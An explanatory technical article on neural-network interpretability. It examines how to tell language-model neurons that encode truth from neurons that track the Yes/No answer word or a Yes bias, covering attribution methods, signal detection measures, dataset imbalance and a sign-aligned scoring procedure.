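# Telling neurons that track truth from neurons that track the Yes or No answer

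## What does it mean for a neuron to encode truth or an answer word?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Interpretability researchers try to find out what each part of the network does. They have often claimed that single units, called neurons, represent recognisable things, such as years or capital cities. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) claimed that some neurons represent truth. Such neurons are hard to recognise. In tests that use yes/no questions, a neuron that tracks whether a claim is true can look the same as one that only makes the model more likely to answer Yes. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Much of the best evidence concerns patterns across many neurons.

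### Neurons, logits and the Yes-No margin

The models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they receive, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

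A neuron is one unit of an MLP. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe its work as reading from the residual stream and writing back to it. In most recent models, among them Llama and OLMo, a neuron has two weight vectors for reading. It compares the (normalised) residual stream x with each and multiplies the results into a single number, its activation:

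$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to near zero. The neuron then adds its output weight vector w_out, scaled by its activation a, to the residual stream. Since a can be negative, the same neuron can add w_out on one question and subtract it on another.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called its logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. For a yes/no question, the useful measure is the Yes-No margin, which is the logit for Yes minus the logit for No just before the model answers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the same kind of measure, the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE.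 For two single tokens, the difference in log probabilities equals the difference in logits because the normalising term cancels.

The margin depends on which tokens count as Yes and No. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), an audit of yes/no scoring in models that read images, lists eight tokens for Yes or No in the LLaMA vocabulary. There are several for each word because adding a capital letter or a leading space makes a separate token. Across 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B began its answers with only two of the eight. A margin computed from a different pair would include at least one token that the model never used to begin an answer.

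A neuron's direct effect on the margin is roughly its activation times the dot product of w_out with the difference between the unembedding vectors for Yes and No. If that dot product is 0.05, an activation of 4 adds 0.2 to the margin and an activation of −4 subtracts 0.2. The estimate ignores the final normalisation and what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it works best for late layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to the whole vocabulary. It describes one neuron that raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, in effect years, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis.

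### Three ways of tying a neuron to a behaviour

The simplest method, activation contrast, compares a unit's activations on two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) did this with GPT-2, filling the blank in a sentence with a stereotyped word and then with an anti-stereotyped one. For truth, the two sets would be true and false claims.

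A contrast establishes a correlation, and it can suggest the wrong direction of effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that suppression neurons, which lower the logits of some set of tokens, activate far more often when the next token is in that set. A neuron that lowers the logit of No could therefore be most active when the model is about to answer No, and a contrast would suggest that it promotes No.

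Attribution estimates how much a neuron's activity moved an output such as the Yes-No margin. The obvious tool is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where it fails with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole of the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes the average gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the actual value and multiplies it by the distance travelled. For a neuron with activation a, baseline a′ and margin m:

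$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigl(a' + \alpha(a - a')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method for a network's inputs, and they prove that the attributions of all inputs add up to the change in the output. That guarantee may not hold inside the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list several versions of the method for internal units that need not satisfy the original axioms. A neuron's attribution can also depend on the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues use the neuron's value on a contrasting input when they have one and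 zero otherwise, and these two baselines can give the same neuron different attributions.

Ablation measures a neuron's effect more directly. Researchers replace the activation with a fixed value, often zero, run the rest of the model, and record how the output changes. If only one neuron varies, the exact integral above equals the drop in the margin from ablating it to the same baseline. The two methods can give different results when the integral is approximated or when many neurons change together.

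*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the answer margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions did not change the answer. The model needed these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular capital.

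### Probes and truth directions

Much of the work on truth looks at many neurons together. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as true or false, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

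*Hidden Commitment* (2026) applies the measure by summing what a selected set of neurons writes along a direction that represents which of two documents the model favors. The sum separates the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with an average of 0.536 for random sets of neurons. However, two of the 100 random sets did at least as well as the selected set, which is a reason to look at the full distribution of random controls as well as their average.

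A truth direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark compute one by subtracting the average activation vector of false statements from that of true statements. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, shifting activations along such a direction made the model more likely to label false statements TRUE, and shifting them the opposite way made it more likely to label true statements FALSE. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way such a direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear next to other true statements in the training text, a model can better predict the next words by distinguishing true statements from false ones. They reproduce this in a one-layer toy transformer. A direction usually involves many neurons, so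 a model can have a truth direction without any single neuron that encodes truth.

### Four variables in one question

The question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" involves four things that are easy to confuse. Proposition truth is whether the claim the question asks about is true, as it is here. The correct answer is the word the dataset marks as right for the question as worded, here Yes. The model's answer is the word the model gives or is about to give. Correctness is whether the model's answer matches the correct answer.

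| Question | Proposition truth | Correct answer | Model's answer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | true | Yes | Yes | right |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | true | Yes | No | wrong |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | false | No | Yes | wrong |
| Is it incorrect that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | true | No | No | right |

When the model makes a mistake, its answer differs from the correct one. Reversing a question's wording changes the correct answer without changing whether the proposition is true. For example, Canberra is still the capital of Australia, but the correct answer becomes No.

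Marks and Tegmark similarly reserve "truth" for factual statements and distinguish it from correct question answering and from compliance. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt has complied, but its sentence is false. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the model's answer further, into the verdict on the proposition, the answer word, and the printed position of that word among the options. A yes/no answer combines all three in one token, so a single answer cannot show which of them determined it.

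### Truth neurons, answer-token neurons and Yes-bias neurons

A truth neuron's activity tracks whether a proposition is true, regardless of which word the correct answer requires. It would respond similarly to the plain and reversed questions about Canberra, even though their correct answers differ, and differently to the question about Sydney.

An answer-token neuron tracks the word the model is about to output. If the model correctly answers Yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and wrongly answers Yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", the neuron would respond the same way both times.

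A Yes-bias neuron pushes towards Yes by about the same amount on every question, so it carries no information about any particular question. Removing it can still flip the answer when the margin between Yes and No is small. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some whole models are strongly biased towards Yes and others strongly towards No, but it measures only their behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether a few neurons or many produce the bias.

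If a truth neuron's output vector pointed straight at Yes, it would help the model answer the plain question about Canberra but hurt it on the reversed one, where the claim is still true and the right answer is No. To help on both, a truth neuron has to act through later parts of the network that combine its signal with the wording of the question.

### Units that follow an output

Some neurons are closely linked to what the model is about to say. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 by hand, in six groups. They named one group "say a capital". They took the neuron with the highest attribution in that group, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied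 its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, rescaling this one neuron could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

The neuron's machine-written description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", but the evidence for its role comes from the intervention. The neuron seems to control what kind of answer comes next. It is not strictly an answer-token neuron, because the capitals of different states are different words.

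The most literal candidate for Yes and No themselves is much weaker. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal units of language models, lists a unit whose label begins "This neuron" and describes it as responding to a plain Yes or No at the start of a reply about factual consistency. The unit is actually a feature, not a neuron, and is one of 131,072 that Neuronpedia lists for the layer-11 residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

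A language model wrote the label. The accompanying text begins "This neuron", but so does the text for another feature in the set, whose label Neuronpedia credits to Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the word "neuron" doesn't show what kind of unit this is. The rest of the entry gives the label little support. A second label for the same unit reads "Citations and references". The tokens the unit promotes most include "vois" and ".templates" but neither Yes nor No, and the page shows no text that activates it.

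*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a better-documented case, a feature that responds to the tokens just before the word "yes", as in "she finally says". This is also a learned feature, but it comes from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP. Both cases make it plausible that a unit could encode an answer token, but neither shows that a single neuron does.

### Why one neuron can carry several signals

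Researchers train sparse autoencoders because single neurons seldom correspond to single features. On a common view, this is because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* calls this view largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, though the success of sparse autoencoders lends it some support.

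*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) split the weight vectors of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B into several components, each linked to its own small set of tokens. Removing one component suppressed one function of the neuron but not the others. If that holds generally, a neuron could respond to true claims in one context and to an upcoming Yes in another.

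Conversely, one signal can be spread over many neurons. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) trained probes to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". A probe on any single neuron did worse than a probe on a group of the best ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested neurons that an earlier study had linked to false answers. They did predict such answers, and suppressing them shifted accuracy, but the selection procedure had picked representatives from larger clusters of correlated neurons. A top-ranked neuron may therefore be correlated with others that would have worked as well.

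None of this makes the neuron a useless unit. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, about as few units as with sparse autoencoder features. It does mean that truth neuron, answer-token neuron and Yes-bias neuron are names for pure cases. As a first approximation, a neuron's activation on a question is

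$$a \approx b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 W + \text{everything else}$$

where T is +1 if the proposition is true and −1 if it is false, and W is +1 if the model is about to say Yes and −1 if it is about to say No. A pure truth neuron has only b₁ and a pure answer-token neuron only b₂. With an output vector that favours Yes, a neuron with only a positive b₀ is a Yes-bias neuron. Nothing in the architecture stops a neuron from having all three.

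## Why are correctness and the word Yes so easily confused?

Let g stand for the correct answer to a yes/no question, with +1 for Yes and −1 for No, and code the model's answer m in the same way. Correctness c is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong, so it is the product of the other two:

$$c = g \times m$$

Any two of these numbers determine the third. For example, if a model says No and is wrong, the correct answer must be Yes. A neuron that tracks one of the three can therefore easily appear to track another. A search for truth neurons has the same problem, because on plainly worded questions, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", g also matches whether the proposition is true (though not when the wording is reversed).

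### Keeping only the right answers

If we drop the questions a model gets wrong because it may not encode those facts, c is always +1 on the remaining questions, so g and m are identical.

In the approximation a ≈ b₀ + b₁T + b₂W, W is the word the model is about to say. On plainly worded questions, T equals g and W equals m. If the model also answers every question correctly, g equals m, so T and W are identical. A neuron's average activation on questions whose correct answer is Yes, minus its average on those whose correct answer is No, is then 2(b₁ + b₂). This difference is 2 for a truth neuron (b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0), an answer-token neuron (b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1) and a neuron with half of each. No statistic can separate the effects of T and W on such data, and adding more correct answers doesn't help. Sign-aligned scoring flips signs according to g, which here is the same as flipping them according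 to m.

The wrong answers provide the missing information because there m = −g, so the same difference is 2(b₁ − b₂). This is 2 for the truth neuron, −2 for the answer-token neuron and 0 for the mixture. Adding the differences for right and wrong answers and dividing by four gives b₁. In practice, a model that is right on 95 per cent of 1,000 questions leaves only 50 errors to work with. Errors also tend to fall on hard questions, so a neuron that responds to difficulty, or to a lack of knowledge, can distort the comparison.

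### A dataset of 200 questions

An analysis that keeps the model's errors can still confuse correctness with the word Yes if it compares all right answers with all wrong ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions whose correct answer is Yes and 100 whose correct answer is No. The model says Yes to 90 questions in the first group and 40 in the second.

| | Correct answer Yes | Correct answer No | Total |
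|---|---|---|---|
| Model says Yes | 90 right | 40 wrong | 130 |
| Model says No | 10 wrong | 60 right | 70 |

The model answers 150 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly. It says Yes in 90 of the correct answers (60 per cent) and 40 of the incorrect ones (80 per cent).

A neuron that is on exactly when the model says Yes can predict errors better than chance, although it carries no information beyond the answer word. If the model says Yes in 80% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, then for a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the neuron is on for only the wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. It has the same value on both with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and AUROC counts ties as half. The neuron therefore predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

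The direction of the effect depends on the model. Another model might say Yes to 60 of the first hundred questions and 10 of the second hundred. It would also be right on 150 questions, but it would say Yes in 40 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. The same kind of neuron would then predict right answers with an AUROC of 0.60. Researchers studying different models might therefore disagree about whether to call it an error neuron or a truth neuron.

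Comparing right and wrong answers within each answer word removes the effect. The neuron is always on for the 130 Yes answers and always off for the 70 No answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both groups. The split also helps to distinguish truth from correctness, because c equals g within the Yes answers and −g within the No answers. On plainly worded questions, a truth neuron that is more active for true claims would be more active on right answers in the Yes group and on wrong answers in the No group. A neuron that tracks correctness would be more active on right answers in both groups.

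A short formula shows when the problem arises. Since m² = 1, the product c × m equals g, and the covariance of correctness with the answer word is

$$\mathrm{cov}(c, m) = \bar{g} - \bar{c}\,\bar{m}$$

where a bar marks an average over the dataset. In the first example the average of g is 0, the average of c is 0.5 and the average of m is 0.3, so the covariance is −0.15. For a model that does better than chance, there are two ways to get a covariance other than zero: the model can favour one word, or the dataset can.

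### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements, separates a model's bias towards one word from its ability to distinguish questions whose correct answer is Yes from those whose correct answer is No. The theory assumes that each question supplies some amount of evidence for Yes and that the model says Yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability as the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of question, in standard deviations. The criterion measures the bias as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

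Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of Yes questions to which the model says Yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of No questions to which it says Yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to language models. With k for the criterion, because c already stands for correctness, they are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

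where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. In the 200-question example H = 0.90 and F = 0.40, so z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −0.25. That gives d′ of about 1.53 and a criterion of about −0.51. A negative criterion is a lean towards Yes, because the threshold sits low enough for weak evidence to pass it.

With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the model would say Yes to about 78 of the first hundred questions and 22 of the second hundred. It would be right on about 156 questions instead of 150. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones would be Yes, so the neuron's AUROC for errors would drop to 0.5. On a balanced dataset, the false signal comes entirely from the criterion.

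The theory also implies that the within-word comparison can make a neuron that tracks Yes look like one that tracks truth. A neuron may follow the strength of the evidence for Yes, as the Yes-No margin does, instead of switching on and off with the word. Its activity would then differ between right and wrong answers even among the Yes answers, because the evidence is stronger on average when Yes is right. In the example, if the evidence has a normal distribution, it averages 0.96 standard deviations above the midpoint when the model rightly says Yes and 0.20 when it wrongly says Yes. Matching the answers on the size of the margin as well as on the word would remove most of this difference.

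*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that a preference for one answer moves the threshold equally for all questions, so it cannot push sensitivity below zero. Laubrock asked six open-weight models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On newspaper segments, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.30 in its chat format, meaning that it favored the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A preference for one answer cannot explain that result.

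### Which way real models lean

People tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them, a habit known as acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for it on nine tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun worded each question in five ways. When the question was whether a clause was valid, for example, a neutral version offered the options "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, whether the model didn't agree, and whether the model disagreed.

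In English, replacing the neutral version with the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers for the second option, now expressed as No, by 31 to 203 per cent. The German and Polish results followed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer No, whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

The plain questions support a lean towards No, but the "disagree" questions are harder to interpret that way because Braun compares the number of No answers with the number of choices of the second option in the neutral version, although No to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first. His counts for the 3,394 English questions allow a comparison that keeps the meaning fixed. The last column gives the share of Yes answers across the "agree" and "disagree" wordings combined, which would be 50 per cent for a model that treated them as opposites.

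| Model | First option, neutral | First option, "agree" (Yes) | First option, "disagree" (No) | Yes across both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

Four of the five models said Yes more often than No across the two wordings, but all five chose the first option less often under both wordings than in the neutral version. That looks more like a tendency to reject the statement than a bias toward the word No, though some of the "disagree" answers may come from models mishandling the double negative.

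Dong and colleagues designed their test to make this distinction. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and the correct answer is Yes when the score is above zero. The researchers fit a curve to each model's share of Yes answers against the score. The model's criterion is the score at which the curve crosses one half.

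Of the 44 open models tested, which had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, 21 ran without step-by-step reasoning and had a well-determined criterion. Of those 21, 18 leaned towards No. The median model in this group said Yes to 47 per cent of the helpful actions and 15 per cent of the harmful ones. A single model with those two rates would have a d′ of about 0.96 and a criterion of about 0.56. The lean can differ even between closely related models, as two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria with opposite signs.

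For 16 models, Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool was a mistake. A model that just needs strong evidence before it approves of an action should say No to the plain question and Yes to the reversed one, while a model that prefers the word No should say No to both. They call the evidence threshold t and the preference for No b. The criterion is then t + b for the plain question and t − b for the reversed one, recoded so that both measure approval of the action.

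Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered No under both polarities. They answered Yes to 15 to 20 per cent of the plain questions and, with one exception at 43 per cent, to 9 to 26 per cent of the reversed ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, t was only 0.32 while b was 3.04, so nearly all of its apparent caution was a preference for the word No. The other twelve models stayed cautious after the researchers removed that preference. Three of them, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, were also among Braun's models. Each had a b of about −0.3, a slight preference for Yes, which fits the recount of his data.

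*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also measures the effect of option order. It covers ten commercial models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas. Its basic measure compares answers to questions about approving a course of action with answers to questions about opposing it. The scale runs from −1 for a model that always says No to +1 for one that always says Yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed Yes first, and the reported components imply a score of about −0.49 when it listed No first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position.

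GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost free of bias on the same measure, at −0.08. But when the prompts replaced Yes and No with the labels A and B, and varied which label meant approval, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A test that only balances the answer words would therefore miss this preference. The questions are moral ones without agreed correct answers, so the experiment measures response preferences, not how well the models recognise facts.

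A model's lean towards Yes or No can also depend on what it knows. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, measure accuracy on No questions minus accuracy on Yes questions. This difference is −0.30 in the 200-question example. They compare it across yes/no questions and two-option versions of the same questions. In four models, the tilt towards No was stronger when the model had to write the word itself. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more negative judgements in binary formats than on continuous scales, though its control experiments suggest that wording and label mapping don't explain the gap.

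Song and colleagues then sorted questions by whether each model had the right knowledge, the wrong knowledge or too little to answer. The bias towards No was strongest when the model had too little knowledge. A neuron that responds to missing knowledge would therefore be more active before many No answers, and someone comparing its activity before Yes and No could mistake it for an answer-token neuron.

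The lean also varies with the prompt, so researchers cannot measure it just once per model. When Laubrock told his models that 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI instead of 20 per cent, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity moved by 0.14. Changing the order of the two options moved the criterion by 0.78. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89 per cent of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. A study of neurons therefore has to report H and F for the exact prompt it used.

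### Datasets with more Yes than No

BoolQ is a widely used set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that 62.31 per cent of the correct answers in the training set are Yes, so a model that always answered Yes would score 62 per cent on it.

The imbalance links the answer word to correctness even when the model doesn't favour either answer. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of the Yes questions and 80 per cent of the No questions. Out of 1,000 questions in BoolQ's proportions, it gives about 800 right answers, of which 498 are Yes, and 200 wrong answers, of which 75 are Yes. Yes therefore makes up 62 per cent of the right answers and 38 per cent of the wrong ones, and a neuron that is on exactly when the model answers Yes predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.62. As long as the model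 is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the AUROC equals the share of Yes questions in the dataset, whatever the model's accuracy. Clark and colleagues put that share at about 80 per cent for the yes/no questions in two other collections, QuAC and MS MARCO, where the same neuron would reach about 0.80.

Drawing equal numbers of Yes and No questions fixes this, but filtering can undo the balance. If a researcher keeps only the questions answered correctly in the 200-question example, 90 Yes questions and 60 No questions remain. Subject matter can also create an imbalance. In a sample of 200 BoolQ questions, Clark and colleagues found that the answer was Yes for 74 per cent of questions about whether an event had happened, against 55 per cent of questions about definitions. A neuron that responds to questions about events would then be slightly more active on Yes questions. The effect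 is probably small, since models given the question without the passage did very badly.

Errors in the answer key add some noise. Three of the researchers carefully relabelled 110 questions and disagreed with the original annotation on 11. They attributed five of these disagreements to annotator mistakes. When the key's answer g is wrong, c flips, and the analysis counts a right answer as an error. Such cases could account for much of a very accurate model's recorded errors.

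### Reading the answer from the wrong tokens

The analysis can also get m wrong if it reads the answer from tokens that the model never uses. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* measures this error for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object appears in an image. An eight-token method takes the highest logit among all eight spellings of "yes" and "no", which reproduces the word the model writes. A two-token method compares only the lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space.

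On the hardest 3,000 questions, half of which had the correct answer Yes, the eight-token method scored 45 per cent of the model's answers as Yes. The two-token method scored 76 per cent of the same answers as Yes, including 924 of the 1,644 that the eight-token method had scored as No. It therefore counted 660 right answers as wrong and 264 wrong answers as right, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.822 to 0.761.

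In signal detection terms, the correct reading gives a d′ of about 1.95 and a criterion of about 0.19, a slight bias towards No. The faulty reading gives a d′ of about 1.58 and a criterion of about −0.95, a strong bias towards Yes. Anyone who used the faulty reading to look for neurons would be trying to explain a bias that the model's answers didn't have. Copying the eight token numbers to another model doesn't solve the problem, because they can stand for unrelated tokens in a different vocabulary. On Qwen2-VL, copying them reduced the F1 score to zero. Looking up the spellings in each model's tokenizer gave F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.92 on all five models in the audit.

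Even with the right spellings, the Yes-No margin can mislead if the model is unlikely to say either word. A margin of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 for Yes, whether the two words together hold 99 per cent of the probability or a billionth of it. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how confident a model is. One of its methods prompts the model to judge whether a quoted answer to a question is true, then uses the probability of the token True as the score. On 500 multiple-choice questions, three Qwen3 models mostly began by answering the quoted question with a letter. True and False together typically held less than a billionth of the probability, and the score predicted whether the model's own answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.503, where 0.5 is chance.

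Comparing the two answers can still be useful when they hold only a tiny share of the probability. When Guo and colleagues compared True with False at the same position, which is equivalent to using a margin, the AUROC rose to 0.660. On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, it rose from 0.473 to 0.860. In another task, the model had to forecast a reader's success by choosing one of five numbers. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers left the AUROC at 0.493, but starting the model's reply for it with words that led into the forecast raised the AUROC to 0.615.

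Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability the model gives the permitted answers, which token is most likely, and what the model writes when its output is unrestricted. For a study of truth neurons, this means confirming that the model is about to say Yes or No before attributing the margin to any neurons.

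## How does sign-aligned scoring work, and what does it leave in?

The sign-aligned score estimates how far a neuron pushes a model towards the correct answer, on average over a set of yes/no questions. The name describes an operation and is not a standard term, though several published methods come close to it. As before, let g be +1 if a question's correct answer is Yes and −1 if it is No. Let A be the neuron's attribution to the Yes-No margin on that question. For N questions the score is

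$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i A_i$$

A positive attribution means that the neuron raised the margin, which helps the model on "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and hurts it on "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?". A neuron that adds 0.2 to the margin on both questions contributes +0.2 to the sum for Canberra and −0.2 for Sydney.

### Correct answer minus wrong answer

Let Δ be the Yes-No margin, the Yes logit minus the No logit, and let g be +1 when the correct answer is Yes and −1 when it is No. Then the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's logit is g × Δ.

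Replacing the output Δ with −Δ flips the sign of a neuron's attribution. This is true for gradients, and also for integrated gradients and drops after ablation if the baseline stays the same. So g × A is the neuron's attribution to "correct minus wrong", and S is the average of g × A. Li and colleagues use a similar difference in *Truth Neurons*, but with the probabilities of two lettered options instead of the logits of Yes and No.

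*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures a similar quantity across whole layers of models that read images. At each layer, it multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and compares the correct token with its competitors. In LLaVA-1.5, little changed in layers 0 to 16, the correct token began to pull ahead around layer 21, and the effect peaked at layer 24. Across the model families, MLP blocks supplied 48 to 82 per cent of the growth at the peak, which gives some reason to look for such contributions among neurons.

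The layer-wise margin also separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA, 0.70 in PaliGemma and 0.63 in Qwen2-VL. Part of this separation follows from how the margin is defined. It measures the correct token's lead over its competitors, and at the last layer that lead is positive exactly when the model is about to answer correctly.

### The procedure

1. Choose questions with a reliable answer key, half with the correct answer Yes and half with No, and fix the prompt.
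2. Run the model on every question and check that it is about to say Yes or No. Record its answer next to the correct one, and keep the questions it gets wrong.
3. Compute the margin from the spellings that the model uses. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), a study of models that misreport the colour or material of objects in images, takes the highest log probability among several spellings of each word. Adding up the probabilities of the spellings is an alternative. The choice can affect the attributions: a neuron that only moves probability from "yes" to "Yes" can raise the maximum, but it leaves the sum unchanged.
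4. Compute each neuron's attribution to the margin at the last token before the answer, with the same method and the same baseline for every question.
5. Multiply each attribution by g and average over the questions.
6. Pick the top neurons on one half of the questions and recompute their scores on the other half. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a test that 5 per cent of them pass by luck would let through about 23,000.

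### What each kind of neuron scores

We can approximate a neuron's attribution in the same way as its activation, with one term for each kind of influence:

$$A \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 m$$

Here m is the model's answer, again +1 for Yes and −1 for No. The first term is a constant push towards Yes, the second a push towards the correct answer, and the third a push towards whatever the model is about to say. Multiplying by g and averaging gives the score. Since g² = 1 and g × m is correctness,

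$$S = \beta_0(2p - 1) + \beta_1 + \beta_2(2q - 1)$$

where p is the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes and q is the model's accuracy.

A Yes-bias neuron with a constant push b scores b(2p − 1), where p is the share of correct answers that are Yes. The score is zero if the classes are balanced. On BoolQ's training set, where about 62 per cent of the correct answers are Yes, the score is about 0.25b.

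An answer-token neuron that pushes by b towards the model's answer scores b(2q − 1), where q is the model's accuracy. This term is zero only if the model is right half the time, and balancing the classes does not change it. At 95 per cent accuracy it is 0.9b, so the score is worst at telling answer-token neurons from truth-tracking ones in the most accurate models.

In the 200-question dataset, the model says Yes to 90 of the 100 Yes questions and 40 of the 100 No questions. Suppose all the questions are plainly worded and four neurons each push by 1 when they act. The truth neuron here pushes towards Yes for true claims and towards No for false ones.

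| Neuron | Attribution | S, all 200 questions | S, the 150 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias neuron | always +1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Truth neuron | +1 if the claim is true, −1 if false | 1 | 1 |
| Answer-token neuron | +1 if the model says Yes, −1 if No | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neuron active only when the correct answer is Yes | +1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The answer-token neuron pushes toward the correct answer on the 150 questions the model gets right and toward the wrong answer on the other 50, so it scores (150 − 50)/200 = 0.5. The last neuron contributes 1 on 100 questions and 0 on the rest. It equals half a Yes-bias neuron plus half a truth neuron, and only the truth half counts towards its score on balanced data.

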